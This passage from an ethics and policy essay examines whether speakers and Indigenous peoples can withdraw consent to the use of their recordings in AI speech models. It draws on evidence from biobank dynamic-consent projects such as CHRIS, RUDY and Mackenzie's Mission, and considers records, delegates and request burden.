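| Unequal information | Researchers know the risks better | Only the developer can see how it trains the model |
| Uncertainty | Participants can't predict the burdens | The developer hasn't yet chosen the later uses |
| No way to spread the risk | A participant can't join many trials | A speaker has one voice |
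| Public trust | People may refuse to enrol | Speakers may refuse to record |

Schaefer and Wertheimer imagine a trial in which participants have had their last treatment and only need to complete three questionnaires. Little is uncertain at that point, so they think it might be acceptable for participants to agree to a financial penalty for dropping out. Speakers recorded for a printed dictionary also face little uncertainty, because they know what the dictionary will be. But nobody yet knows what a later buyer will do with version 4 of an AI system.

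The argument from trust depends on how people react. *If you give them your little finger* reanalyses focus groups held 16 years earlier with people who had stayed in a biobank (a store of samples and data for research) and people who had left. Both groups worried about new uses of their material. Those who left had lost trust in the institution, while those who stayed trusted it to protect their interests. By the time of the new analysis, the developments they had feared were starting to happen.

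Support for a right to withdraw varies, however. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, 62.6% of patients wanted a right to withdraw at any time. The study cites figures of 71.2% from Alberta and only 28.8% from 600 Egyptian patients asked about blood samples. A developer would need to ask the speakers how much the right matters to them.

McConnell's point about complicity doesn't depend on the body, or even on anyone hearing the speaker's voice. A speaker who learns that the police use the recogniser on tapped calls may want no part in it. She has a reason to withdraw even if her five hours make no noticeable difference to the result.

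Withdrawal may not work even when someone has a good reason for it. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) discusses cell lines that scientists can multiply indefinitely, send around the world and turn into other products. Developers can similarly copy and adapt an AI model. Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawing from a biobank now means prohibiting future uses of material already collected.

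### Four conflicts within a people

The case for letting a people withdraw consent has to rest on its control over its own development rather than on bodily protection, since a people has no body. *Free Prior Informed Consent Protocols as Instruments of Autonomy* (Doyle, Rojas Garzon and colleagues, 2019) describes giving or withholding this consent as a choice about the kind of development a people wants. If a people can make this choice only once, before it has seen the AI system work, it has limited control over its own development.

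Dougherty's concern about mistakes is also more serious for groups. Bethany's latest statement settles whether the neighbour may cross her lawn, but a people may decide through a council, an assembly or several villages. A developer that hears one angry speech at a meeting therefore can't tell whether consent has ended. Some peoples have written consent protocols that set out who represents them and how they decide. The Juruna in Brazil completed theirs in 2017, while facing the Belo Sun mining project. In 2018 a federal court suspended the project and affirmed the need to respect the protocol. A protocol could also name who may withdraw consent, and how.

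The recordings in the speech case need permission from each speaker and from the people as a group. Each party can withdraw its own permission but not the other's.

Suppose the people consents as a group and one speaker later withdraws. She can remove her own five hours of speech, and the licence for the other 995 hours continues. The council can't overrule her, because its approval never replaced hers. She can't end the project alone, although many speakers withdrawing separately might. If 150 of the 200 leave, too little speech may remain to retrain the recogniser, even though the people never withdrew its consent. The agreement could require the developer to consult the council again if the collection falls below a certain size.

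A villager who never recorded anything has less power on her own than one who did. She can ask the council not to transcribe her words at a meeting, but she can't forbid the village to use the recogniser, just as one resident can't veto a dam that her people has approved. If free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) belonged to individuals, every member would have a veto, and a people could hardly approve anything.

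The reverse conflict, in which the people withdraws but a speaker wants to continue because the developer pays her, is harder. Her consent can't replace the people's, because a developer that had lost the council's support could then pay a few willing speakers instead. The developer would therefore have to stop using the traditional stories she recited. But a people's authority over its heritage doesn't obviously extend to a member's everyday conversation, and a council that stopped her from recording her own memoirs would be restricting her freedom more than protecting the people from outsiders. Article 34 of the Declaration protects Indigenous institutions "in accordance with international human rights standards", which gives her some basis for objecting.

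Her claim is strongest if she depends on the system, for example because she has lost her speech to illness and talks through version 3. The people could end the developer's licence but let her keep a private copy that produces only her voice. The other speakers, whose recordings also shaped that copy, would have to accept the exception.

A change of leadership is easier in principle, because the people gave the consent. It doesn't lapse when councillors leave office, just as a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties. The new council may withdraw consent if the people's rules give it that power, but if an assembly approved the project, the council should normally put withdrawal to the assembly. New leaders can't make past training wrongful if their predecessors had a mandate and the consent covered that training.

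Written rules help outsiders tell whether a group has changed its decision or only its leaders. The Wampis in Peru issued a statute when they declared their own territorial government in 2015, and later began to develop a consent protocol based on that statute.

The remaining conflict arises when the people are divided and their rules produce no decision. If this happens before approval, there is no consent. If it happens after approval, carrying on as before favours the developer, but stopping everything would let any group large enough to block a decision shut down a service that others use. A reasonable compromise is to let the recogniser keep transcribing the archive while the developer suspends retraining, voice generation and any sale. Sun's argument about doubt supports this, since waiting will usually wrong fewer people than going ahead without consent.

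If villages disagree with one another, the operator can also switch off the service in those that object, though this won't settle a dispute over training.

Outsiders can make divisions worse. Doyle and colleagues describe threats against community leaders, and killings, as a central challenge to using protocols in Colombia. They see an advantage in peoples developing their rules without the pressure of an ongoing consultation. A developer that funds one faction's campaign should not benefit from any deadlock that follows.

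### Can one generation bind the next?

Some philosophers treat each stage of a person's life as a separate moral being. Dougherty objects that, on this view, nobody could bind her later self with a promise. A people does consist of separate beings, and nearly all of them will be different in a hundred years, but it will still be the same people. If free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) belongs to the people, an agreement it made in 2026 can still be its agreement in 2056, when many of those who voted for it have died. If consent belonged only to individuals, each child could reject the agreement on reaching adulthood, and long agreements would be almost impossible.

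But later members have the same claim to self-determination. A people can use that right to grant a ten-year licence, but a perpetual, irrevocable licence for every future use gives much of the right away. John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because giving up all future freedom defeats the purpose of protecting it. Chwang replies that a participant who waives the right to leave a study gives up only a little freedom for a limited time. A perpetual language licence is far less serious than slavery, but Chwang's reply doesn't cover it because the licence has no time limit.

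A fixed term with renewal would fit both claims, and the Expert Mechanism's 2018 study recommends review and renewal. One generation could bind the next for the rest of the term, but those alive when it ended would decide whether to renew it. A speaker can't withdraw her individual consent after she dies, but her people can still withdraw their own permission for the stories she told.

No council can recall every copy of a model's weights once they are published, so publication can bind later generations whatever the contract says. Chwang argues that irreversible decisions, such as amputations, should require stronger proof that the person really wants them rather than be banned. By the same reasoning, a people might let its council approve training but require a full assembly to approve publication.

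### Holding others up

The strongest objection to an open right to withdraw is that it can harm people who relied on consent in good faith. Suppose the developer spends $2 million on the recogniser, and the agreement lets a clinic use it with patients who speak only the people's language. The council could then threaten to withdraw unless the developer triples the licence fee. Economists call it a hold-up when one party waits until the other has spent money it can't recover and then demands better terms.

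A developer that expects a hold-up may build for a larger language instead, so the people could go without a recogniser they wanted. Chwang similarly argues that if research participants can't waive the right to leave, some studies will never begin, and others will lose their value after researchers have spent the money. The clinic's patients might suffer most, although they had no part in the dispute.

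A developer can also use a people's dependence to demand better terms. Once the archive depends on the recogniser, the developer can raise the recogniser's price or shut it down. The developer can also reduce its own risk by working in twenty languages, which a people can't do. Making consent irrevocable would stop the council from threatening to withdraw, but the developer could still threaten to. It would be fairer to agree on how either side can leave.

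A notice period is the simplest protection. Six months might give the clinic time to hire interpreters. The period should cover only services that people depend on, because otherwise the developer could train another model on the recordings before it ended. The council would also need a way to suspend a use immediately in an emergency, such as criminals using version 3 to defraud villagers.

The parties can also agree beforehand on what will continue after withdrawal. When participants leave a clinical trial early, it can be hard to judge whether the treatment is safe. Capell, Wynia and their co-authors (2021) argue in *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* that researchers may require passive follow-up, which demands nothing further of participants, if they explain this when they first seek consent. In the speech project, the developer might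 keep a record of the recogniser's errors so that the clinic could check old transcripts, but promise not to train on that record.

Financial terms can protect the developer, but they can also make withdrawal unaffordable. Schaefer and Wertheimer think it is acceptable for researchers to pay participants only if they complete the study, just as a customer need not pay for a half-finished portrait. A developer could similarly pay the licence fee in yearly instalments, so that a people that withdrew early would lose only the remaining payments. But if a clause required the people to repay the whole $2 million, few small peoples could afford to use their right to withdraw.

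The developer might instead ask for a guaranteed minimum term, which is a temporary waiver of the right to withdraw. Chwang's argument has some force here, because if nobody will build the recogniser without a two-year guarantee, a ban on waivers denies the people a bargain they may reasonably want.

If people can waive the right to withdraw, every developer may demand a waiver. Schaefer and Wertheimer compare this with a minimum wage that workers could sign away, which would protect nobody. Chwang doubts that this would happen in research, because researchers struggle to find participants and most people can do without a study. But Schaefer and Wertheimer note that participants generally can't negotiate the terms of consent. A people with few remaining speakers of its language and only one interested developer may be in a weaker position than Chwang's participants, because if it refuses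 the offer, it may not be able to wait for another.

These risks justify limiting waivers more than banning them. Simmons (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, notes that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave or commit a crime. Lawmakers could also refuse to enforce perpetual waivers of a people's consent but allow a two-year guarantee for a named use, such as transcription at the clinic. The council could give that guarantee only for the people's own permission. It couldn't promise that all 200 speakers would stay, so the developer would still need a plan for continuing without some of their recordings.

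## How has dynamic consent worked in biobanks?

People give a biobank their samples and health data before anyone has planned all the research, much as the 200 speakers would record before anyone knew every later use. Biobanks have faced this problem for longer than AI developers, and several have let participants revise their choices over the years. In all these projects, each participant consents individually.

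### Consent to unplanned research

In an ordinary trial, researchers can ask people to consent to one procedure with a known length and purpose. A biobank has no such procedure, as Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) point out in *Dynamic consent*. Many teams use the same samples, often in different countries, for questions that may arise long after participants gave blood. Participants also have more reason to worry about their privacy than about physical harm. The biobank could ask everyone again before each study, but this is slow and expensive, and the study loses participants the biobank can't find.

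Many biobanks use broad consent instead of dynamic consent. Participants agree once to a range of future uses, and an oversight body decides on each use. Critics see this as agreeing to "unknown research projects x, y, z", in the words of the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2016) at Uppsala University. Defenders answer that people can understand the rules that will govern the research even if they can't know what the projects will be. Some biobanks, such as UK Biobank, also send participants regular updates.

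Broad consent has not always been legally sufficient. Italy's 2003 privacy code required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies. In Sweden, the LifeGene biobank had to suspend its work because it relied on broad consent, according to *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017).

Kaye and colleagues developed dynamic consent in EnCoRe, a project that ran from 2008 to 2012 with three biobanks in Oxford. Researchers in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, had been working on a similar "interactive" consent since the early 2000s, partly because of a new privacy code.

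The term "dynamic consent" now covers both the interface technology and the rule that researchers need each participant's consent to each new study. Bruns and Winkler (2024) separate the two in another paper called *Dynamic consent*. A biobank can adopt the interface without the rule, and most of the projects described below have done so.

### From first consent to enforcement

The process that Kaye and colleagues describe starts with a consent step in which a participant learns about the biobank and makes her first choices. She might permit all approved research, ask the biobank to approach her case by case, or set different preferences for different kinds of research. She can choose only among the options that the biobank decides to offer.

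The system then records her choices in a personal profile that she can open at any time. A paper form also records choices, but a researcher in another country can't easily check it. CTRL (pronounced "control"), a platform built by the research network Australian Genomics, links participants' answers to standard computer-readable codes. Haas, Teare and colleagues (2021) explain in *'CTRL'* that an international alliance designed the codes to describe the permitted uses of whole datasets. The CTRL team applied them to individuals, so that software could in principle identify a person who allows university research but not research by companies.

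When the biobank plans something new, it notifies participants through the channel they prefer and as often as they wish. The RUDY study, which covers rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels in the United Kingdom, emails participants when it adds a sub-study or makes a substantial change. Teare, Hogg and colleagues (2017), in *The RUDY study*, report that each new option is set to "no" until the participant selects it. Participants who don't respond are therefore treated as having refused, whereas under broad consent an approved study can go ahead without their response.

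A participant can change a choice by logging in and ticking a different box. She can leave one kind of research and stay in the biobank, whereas older systems often offer only complete withdrawal. Kaye and colleagues expect fewer people to leave altogether if they can object to a particular use.

Enforcement is the hardest step. Kaye and colleagues propose "sticky policies", machine-readable rules that stay attached to data when a biobank shares the data. Encryption would bind the data and rules together. Homomorphic encryption would also let researchers run calculations on encrypted data and decrypt only the result.

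RUDY uses a simpler method. When a researcher asks for data, its staff check participants' current permissions and release only what those permissions allow. If a participant changes a choice, the change affects later releases. In 2026, the CTRL team still listed connecting its platform to the systems that release data as future work.

Few projects have built the full dynamic consent design. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* (Wallace and Miola, 2021) cites a survey of five large studies with dynamic consent interfaces. None had every feature on the survey's list, and the only feature all five shared was a way to withdraw.

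### Ten years in South Tyrol

The longest-running example is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study, which investigates how genes, environment and habits affect chronic disease. It recruited 13,393 adults from one rural valley between 2011 and 2018, exceeding its target of 10,000. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) describe its experience in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*.

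*The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* reports that participants received a brochure at home and then watched a nine-minute film at the study centre. They could ask an assistant questions before completing the consent form on a screen. The form described the research areas broadly, as heart, nerve and metabolic disease and cancer, but specified who could use the data and under what rules.

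| Subject of the question | First choice | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and samples at the visit | "Yes" required | Not possible |
| Processing and storing data, keeping samples | "Yes" required | Only by withdrawing |
| Research purpose, use of family trees, no payment | "Yes" required | Not possible |
| Sharing data with research partners | Free | Possible at any time |
| Sharing data through scientific databases | Free | Possible at any time |
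| Contact about information and new studies | Free | Possible at any time |
| Data and samples after death or incapacity | Three options | Possible at any time |
| Receiving individual results | Four options | Possible at any time |

Consent in CHRIS is close to broad consent with adjustable settings. An internal committee handles requests for data and samples, according to *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks*, and participants don't vote on each project. A participant can keep her data away from all outside partners, but if she allows sharing, the committee decides which requests to approve. An ethics board and a scientific board oversee the study from outside, and an evaluation committee that includes participants reviews major changes.

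Of the 13,389 participants whose choices Mascalzoni and colleagues analysed, 99.7% allowed sharing with research partners and 98.6% allowed sharing through databases. Participants differed more on what should happen if they died or became incapacitated. About 86% allowed further research, 9% wanted their data and samples anonymised, and 5% wanted them destroyed.

Only 22 participants, or about one in 600, changed any choice by 2018. The most common change, made 14 times, concerned whether to hear about medically relevant findings. Eight changes concerned death or incapacity, and nine concerned data sharing. People made their changes between one day and 2,069 days after first consenting, with a median of 18 days. The study can't have changed much in 18 days, so many of them seem to have been reconsidering their original answers.

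These figures show that a biobank can offer revisable choices to thousands of people and still keep nearly all of its data available, but not that dynamic consent produced the high rates of sharing. CHRIS had no comparison group, and it also had local doctors' support and staff who spoke the valley's German dialect. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who work on the study, acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate its outcomes.

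The low number of changes is also hard to interpret, because participants may have been content or may have forgotten that they could change anything. Wallace and Miola quote a 2020 study by Pacyna and colleagues, which found that biobank participants' first preferences don't reliably predict their long-term opinions. If so, some people may change their minds without logging in.

People can value a right even if they seldom use it. In a 2014 survey of some CHRIS participants, respondents valued being able to change their choices. Mascalzoni and colleagues add that people who stop wanting to share data can remain in the study, and that some might never have joined without this option. That is plausible, but only a comparison with a similar biobank that lacked the option could show how many people joined because of it.

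The interface also helped when the study changed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CHRIS contacted more than 4,000 people within a short period about a new study, with consent given entirely online. Before its follow-up phase, the team asked participants how they wanted to receive genetic results and used their answers to rewrite that part of the consent form. The new version offered separate choices for four types of result, each illustrated by a disease.

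### What prompts people to choose

Australian Genomics first tested the CTRL platform with 600 people in a study of genetic heart disease. Only 91 registered, according to *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023). Participants had already joined the study by another route, so they could ignore the platform and lose nothing. Most of those who registered logged in once, and nobody came back to change a choice over the more than two years that the evaluation covered.

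The evaluation found no significant differences between users and non-users in trust, satisfaction, regret or knowledge of genetic testing, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Haas and colleagues ask how much to invest in such platforms if people hardly use them.

The answers support letting users choose who can use their samples and data. Of the 91 users, 82% allowed universities to use them, but only 45% allowed companies to. A single yes-or-no question would have hidden this difference.

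Mackenzie's Mission, a later and much larger Australian project, offered couples a test for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition, and adapted CTRL to enrol them. In *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 18,212 people. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future research, and 23.5% did so. The rest gave broad consent on another page.

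The layout of the website had a large effect on whether participants answered the detailed consent questions. Most participants had to open an optional page from a menu to see the questions, and about 23% of them answered at least one. Of those who answered none, 91% had never opened the page. Another 86 people, most of whom had run into technical problems, used a version that showed the questions during enrolment, and 87% of them answered, although the questions were still optional. Haas and colleagues accept that broad consent may not have been an active preference for the roughly three-quarters of the first group who made no detailed choices.

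In Mackenzie's Mission, 272 of the 4,081 portal users who made detailed choices later changed at least one. They made about 61% of their changes within an hour of their first selection, probably while still filling in the page. The most common change was from "unsure" to "yes".

Some later changes followed particular events. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people changed their answers. After the team emailed everyone that the portal would close in 92 days and that their choices would then be final, 43 people made 219 changes before it closed. News of two large data breaches at Australian companies had almost no effect, although one person made five answers more restrictive after the second.

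In the earlier heart study, by contrast, the team told 50 people that it had shared their data, and none logged in to change anything. They had asked for these notices and had already permitted the sharing, so they had little to decide. People have a reason to review their choices when they receive a test result or face a deadline. A biobank that sends only routine news may therefore see few changes, even if some participants would answer differently when asked.

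RUDY's participants had more reason to be interested, because they had rare diseases that few researchers studied. *The RUDY study platform* (Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that by March 2016 the study had recruited 380 people, of whom one had withdrawn and two had changed their choices. Both changes gave researchers more permission. One explanation is that RUDY sets new options to "no" by default, so people have to opt in.

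RUDY's clearest practical gain was speed. When the study began to include unaffected relatives, it needed fresh consent to link their data with patients' data. Teare and colleagues report that this took two weeks and estimate that letters and signed forms would have taken about six months. They didn't compare the two methods directly, but email is clearly faster than post. Faster contact also makes it harder for a biobank to justify not seeking fresh consent.

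Patients also helped to run RUDY. A forum of 21 patients and parents tested new features, proposed research topics, and sent representatives to the committee that approved access to data. Patients said the amount of data RUDY collected worried them, but the option to join one sub-study at a time reassured them. Because patients had helped to design the study, the effect of the consent interface is difficult to separate from the effect of their involvement.

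### Participants who were content without it

EXCEED, a health study in Leicester with more than 10,000 participants, already had broad consent when its researchers considered adding a dynamic consent interface. Wallace and Miola expected participants to welcome the idea, but after holding four small discussion groups in 2019, they concluded that their hypothesis was wrong.

People liked the features for updating their addresses, choosing between levels of withdrawal and learning what the research had found. Some could no longer remember what they had agreed to and thought a reminder would help. But the participants trusted the researchers and saw little need for more control. One man said, "don't bother us with lots and lots of questions". Several feared that a new online system would make their data less secure.

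Wallace and Miola concluded that an interface could do more harm than good to a relationship that was working well. But their participants came from EXCEED's own engagement group and were probably more loyal than average, since people who distrusted the study were unlikely to attend.

Even in these groups, trust was conditional. In 2019, the same man was happy to leave decisions to the university and didn't want to answer questions, but he worried that universities might come under different political pressures in five or ten years. If the institution changed, he might want to answer questions, and an existing interface would then be more useful to him than one the university had yet to build.

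### Fatigue, exclusion and cost

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) wrote the best-known critique, *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2013) described one of their worries, that hundreds of thousands of people would spend the rest of their lives as "ethical gate-keepers", deciding on one project after another, while researchers could come and go as they pleased. Tired participants might stop reading and click whatever made the message disappear.

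Kaye and colleagues reply that nobody has to participate so actively. A person can give broad consent through the interface, turn off the updates and become more involved later. This answers the objection for biobanks that offer those settings, but not for biobanks that strictly require consent to every study.

There is little evidence on whether repeated requests cause fatigue. Haas and colleagues saw no sign of it in the heart study, where more than 90% of those who registered completed all the questions. But the 50 people who received notices got only one or two each, probably too few to cause it. CHRIS avoids the problem by leaving decisions about individual projects to its committee. EXCEED participants thought two or three contacts a year would be about right, far fewer than a busy biobank would need if it asked about every study.

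Another objection is that an online system excludes people who are old, poor or unused to computers. In South Tyrol, 60% of people used the internet in 2010 and 79% in 2018, and older CHRIS participants found the platform harder to use. The study therefore also accepted changes by telephone, provided paper materials and had assistants help people at the centre.

In the CTRL evaluation, users and non-users had similar levels of education. But both groups had already joined a genetic study, and the team lacked reliable data on ethnicity. RUDY offered paper forms, but nobody needed them because relatives could provide internet access. Most of its participants had registered online, so we can't tell from RUDY how many people never found it.

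Cost is the least studied of these problems. Kaye and colleagues expected savings on recruitment and paperwork to eventually offset the cost of the technology, but left detailed calculations to later work. In 2023 Haas and colleagues were still calling for cost-effectiveness studies. Their software is free to reuse, which lowers the initial cost, but someone must keep the system secure and answer participants' questions for as long as the biobank uses the data.

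Mackenzie's Mission shows what can happen when funding for a platform has an end date. Participants could revise their consent for about three years. Once the portal closed, their last choices became final, even though researchers could still request the data. CHRIS plans to store samples for 30 years, and its participants will need a working way to change their choices throughout that time.

### Oversight and the public good

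Steinsbekk and colleagues also argue that dynamic consent risks shifting the ethical review of research onto individual participants. An ethics committee can compare a project's risks and benefits and demand changes, while a participant with a short summary can only accept or refuse. If researchers came to treat thousands of online consents as proof that a project was ethical, the committee's work might seem less necessary.

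CHRIS and RUDY both kept their committees, which could still reject uses that participants had agreed to. Mascalzoni and colleagues think that critics have misunderstood this arrangement. They cite Sheehan and colleagues (2019) among these critics, in connection with fears that dynamic consent could weaken the authority of oversight bodies and harm research as a public good. Their reply is convincing about the authority of oversight bodies, as long as participants' choices can only narrow what the committee permits.

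Detailed consent choices may reduce a biobank's benefit to the public. A biobank is most useful when its data are complete, and if the people who refuse differ from those who agree, the results may mislead researchers. Haas and colleagues argue that these choices don't seriously limit research, because around 80% of people permit sharing.

In Mackenzie's Mission, 82% of those who answered allowed their data to be used for health research, but only 59% allowed use by governments and 34% by companies. If the project had shown the questions to everyone during enrolment, many more people might have refused use by companies, which develop most new drugs. Giving people a real chance to refuse means losing some data. Whether that loss is too great depends on the research, and a committee could reasonably want to know how many people object to a use before approving it.

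Steinsbekk and colleagues also warn of the "therapeutic misconception", in which people mistake research for medical care. Frequent personal messages could encourage this mistake. The worry is plausible, since EXCEED's participants were eager for any result that might improve their own or their family's health. A biobank that returns results needs to explain that it isn't monitoring each participant's health as a doctor would.

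### Does more choice mean more autonomy?

Bruns and Winkler challenge the main moral argument for asking participants to consent to each study, which is that it respects autonomy better than broad consent. They argue that if participants need to know more about later projects, a biobank can tell them about each one without requiring a new decision, and anyone who dislikes a project can then withdraw. And if broad consent were too uninformed to be valid, biobanks would have to refuse it even from people who wanted to give it.

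Bruns and Winkler then consider control, using an invented donor, Melvin, who accepts one study and rejects another. He might have pressed the wrong button, or he might not want women to lead research on his data. They think respect for autonomy doesn't require researchers to act on such choices. They also argue that individual consent is the wrong way to correct wider injustices, such as medicine's neglect of women's health, because a donor has authority only over her own samples.

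The second argument is sound, but Melvin's case proves less than Bruns and Winkler suggest. Under the broad consent they defend, he may withdraw entirely at any time, and his reason could be just as foolish or sexist. They acknowledge that this problem affects informed consent in general. If a biobank accepts a bad reason for leaving altogether, it's unclear why it should examine the reasons for leaving one study. A confirmation message would address the risk of pressing the wrong button.

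Surveys have found different preferences among consent models. Bruns and Winkler cite a survey of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent, and separate consent for each study was the least popular option. Haas and colleagues cite a Japanese survey in which 61% preferred specific or dynamic consent, and a review which found that Americans supported broad consent only when researchers offered them no alternative.

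Recent proposals combine broad and dynamic consent. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), based on interviews, recommends "dynamic broad consent", in which participants would agree broadly, receive regular news of finished and planned studies, and be able to withdraw from one study or all of them. Steinsbekk and colleagues had already suggested that broad consent could borrow dynamic consent's methods of communication, and Bruns and Winkler accept the use of interfaces for this purpose.

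European law may reduce the role of either kind of consent. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules but contains no new data on participants. Under the European Health Data Space, whose main obligations for reusing health data apply from 2029, public bodies will issue permits for many large research projects without asking each person. Phuyal and colleagues see more scope for dynamic consent where people actively contribute their own data, for example through health apps or donation schemes.

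Biobanks that do ask participants about new studies still disagree, mainly about how to treat people who don't reply. Under dynamic broad consent, a participant who ignores a notice stays in the new study, while under RUDY's rule she stays out until she agrees. None of these projects randomly assigned people to one rule or the other, so nobody knows how many would be included in research they would have refused, or miss research they would have joined.

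## Can dynamic consent work for AI models and for whole peoples?

RUDY, the rare-disease study, keeps participants' data separate from anything researchers have learned from the data, so it can still leave out a participant who doesn't reply. A speaker can restrict the use of her recordings by changing a setting in her profile, but that doesn't undo the training of an AI model. Dynamic consent therefore works best for decisions that a developer hasn't made yet.

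### From stored data to weights

| Feature of dynamic consent | In a biobank | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of choices | Governs stored samples and data | Works the same way for stored recordings |
| Notice of a new use | Comes before each study | Possible before retraining or a sale, but not before every output |
| Approval of each use | A committee considers one project at a time | One model serves many uses at once, so software has to check requests |
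| Change of mind | Staff leave her data out of the next release | The developer can leave her out of the next training run, but the old weights remain |
| Tracing recipients | Access agreements name the researchers | Needs a list of all copies and of models built from them |

Biobanks have some of the same problems, since researchers take away copies of data and may train models on them. But much biobank research ends in a finding, such as a link between a gene and a disease, that makes no further use of a participant's data. A voice generator uses what it learned to produce something new each time someone runs it.

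A developer can keep more of a biobank's advantages by leaving some data out of training. Open Sovereignty Lab's *Digital Colonization and Consent*, part of a guide for tribes in the United States, describes a tiered model from a 2026 summit. Basic questions get general answers, while tailored answers that draw on a tribe's own data require explicit opt-in consent. If the system looks up those data in a separate store, the tribe can close it and the next answer won't use them. This could work for a people's dictionary or written stories, but a speech recogniser has to learn the sounds of a language through training.

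People affected by a system need different choices from people whose data it contains. A villager might want a setting that stops version 1 from transcribing her at meetings. The operator could apply it without changing the model's weights, but software that automatically skipped her words would first have to recognise her voice, and she might object to that more than to being transcribed. It would be simpler to ask at the start of the meeting whether she wants to be transcribed.

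### Records, decisions and enforcement

Suppose one of the 200 speakers still permits transcription but no longer permits voice generation. To act on this, the developer needs a record linking each of her recordings to her consent and the people's licence, including the scope and end date of both. It also needs to know which recordings went into each version of the model and which older model that version started from. If the developer made version 3 by fine-tuning version 2 on ten other speakers, her recordings won't appear in version 3's own dataset. But version 2 was trained on them, so the developer has to check every earlier version the model was built from.

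The developer also needs a list of everyone who holds a copy. The buyer of version 4 must receive the notice, and the sale contract must require them to act on it, pass it on and confirm the result by a set date.

No such list exists for a model that anyone can download. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026) gives an example. Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada from recordings it had scraped, apparently in breach of the supplier's terms. It released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. The researcher Aidan Pine and the two language organisations that co-wrote the paper call for "continued" consent, including before anyone deploys or distributes a model, its training data or its synthetic speech.

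Phuyal and colleagues propose a three-stage design for European health data that could supply part of this machinery. In the first stage, consent administration, a patient proves who she is with a secure digital identity and chooses which uses to allow. The system saves her choices in a standard format that other computers can read. It also puts a timestamped digital fingerprint of the record on a shared ledger so others can detect tampering, but keeps her health data off it.

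The consent decision comes next. When a researcher applies for data, software checks that the consent record is genuine and that the patient hasn't withdrawn. It then checks the application against data protection law and the conditions of the official permit, and issues a digital token that allows the use, refuses it or allows it with conditions.

Approved users can analyse data in a secure processing environment but cannot take them away. The environment enforces consent by checking the token, allowing only the analysis the token covers and logging what users do. If the patient withdraws consent, the connected systems receive a signal and block further access.

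For an AI model, the effect of withdrawing consent depends on whether the weights may leave this environment. If the developer trains a recogniser inside and takes the weights out, a later withdrawal blocks access only to the recordings. If the weights stay inside and users send in their audio, the operator can also stop particular uses of the model. Under that arrangement, the developer could sell access to the recogniser but not copies of it.

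Nobody could run this design across Europe today. Phuyal and colleagues point out that the GDPR has no rules on how a withdrawal should reach later holders of the data, or on what to do once a model has been trained on the data. National laws also differ. Finland permits broad reuse of health data by statute, while Norway approves individual projects.

The technology is incomplete too. Many health systems still record consent in PDF forms or free text, which software can't reliably turn into access rules. Shared ledgers for consent remain largely experimental, and a ledger that nobody can alter may conflict with the right to erasure, even if it holds only hashes of records. The system would also be expensive, and people without good internet access might struggle to use it. Phuyal and colleagues call for pilot projects to measure the costs and benefits.

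Anonymisation affects individuals and peoples differently. Once data are truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies, and a person can no longer control them by withdrawing consent. Replacing her name with a code doesn't make the data anonymous, because someone could still link the code to her. But even perfect anonymisation would leave a people's claim intact, since the stories and the language would still be theirs. The law may not protect that claim. Kukutai (2024) notes in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights.

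### 240 requests a year

Suppose a person's data are in 20 models, and each developer updates its model monthly. If every update required a consent request, she would receive 240 a year, or about two every three days. At three minutes each, they would take her 12 hours a year. EXCEED's participants wanted only two or three contacts a year.

Standing preferences, which are rules she sets in advance, are one of several ways to reduce the burden. The table is based on the assumption that they can settle nine out of ten updates.

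| Arrangement | Messages a year | Decisions a year | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per update | 240 | 240 | Only her time |
| Monthly batches | 12 | 240 | A prompt say on each update |
| Standing preferences | 24 | 24 | Her own judgement of 216 updates |
| Standing preferences and monthly batches | At most 12 | 24 | Both of the above |
| A delegate, with a yearly review | 1 | 1 | Direct control over all 240 updates |

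Batching would interrupt her less often, but she would still have to decide on 20 updates each month, which would take an hour. An "accept all" button would shorten this to a second, but a person who always pressed it would in effect be giving broad consent. Batching also creates delays, because an update that is ready just after one batch goes out has to wait almost a month for the next, unless the developer releases it before she answers.

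Standing preferences save much more time. A speaker could allow retraining for transcription, refuse voice generation and ask to hear about any new operator. But somebody has to decide which rule an update falls under, and a developer has an interest in calling it routine. The speaker's rules may also stop reflecting her views over time. An expiry date, perhaps after two years, would limit this problem but add one more request.

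A delegate can save the most work. If all 200 speakers were in the same 20 models, asking each speaker about every update would take 48,000 requests a year. A delegate acting for all of them could examine each of the 240 updates once and perhaps pay an engineer to test the important ones. However, a careless or dishonest delegate could make the same bad decision for all 200 people, so each speaker needs to be able to dismiss the delegate, and the developer shouldn't choose the delegate.

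If speakers choose their people's council as their delegate, the council both gives or refuses the people's consent and exercises individual permissions that speakers can take back. The records must show in which of these roles it acted. Otherwise a developer could mistake a speaker's change of delegate for a withdrawal by the people.

Frequent requests also make silence harder to handle. Suppose half of the speakers miss one month's message, and the developer follows RUDY's rule that no reply means no. It would have to train that month's version on 500 hours instead of 1,000, and the next month a different 100 speakers might be missing. The recogniser's quality could vary from month to month because some speakers were on holiday. If the developer instead continued training from last month's weights, the rule would achieve little, because the model would still reflect the missing speakers'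 data. Standing preferences avoid this by making each speaker's last considered answer the default.

### A standing body for a people

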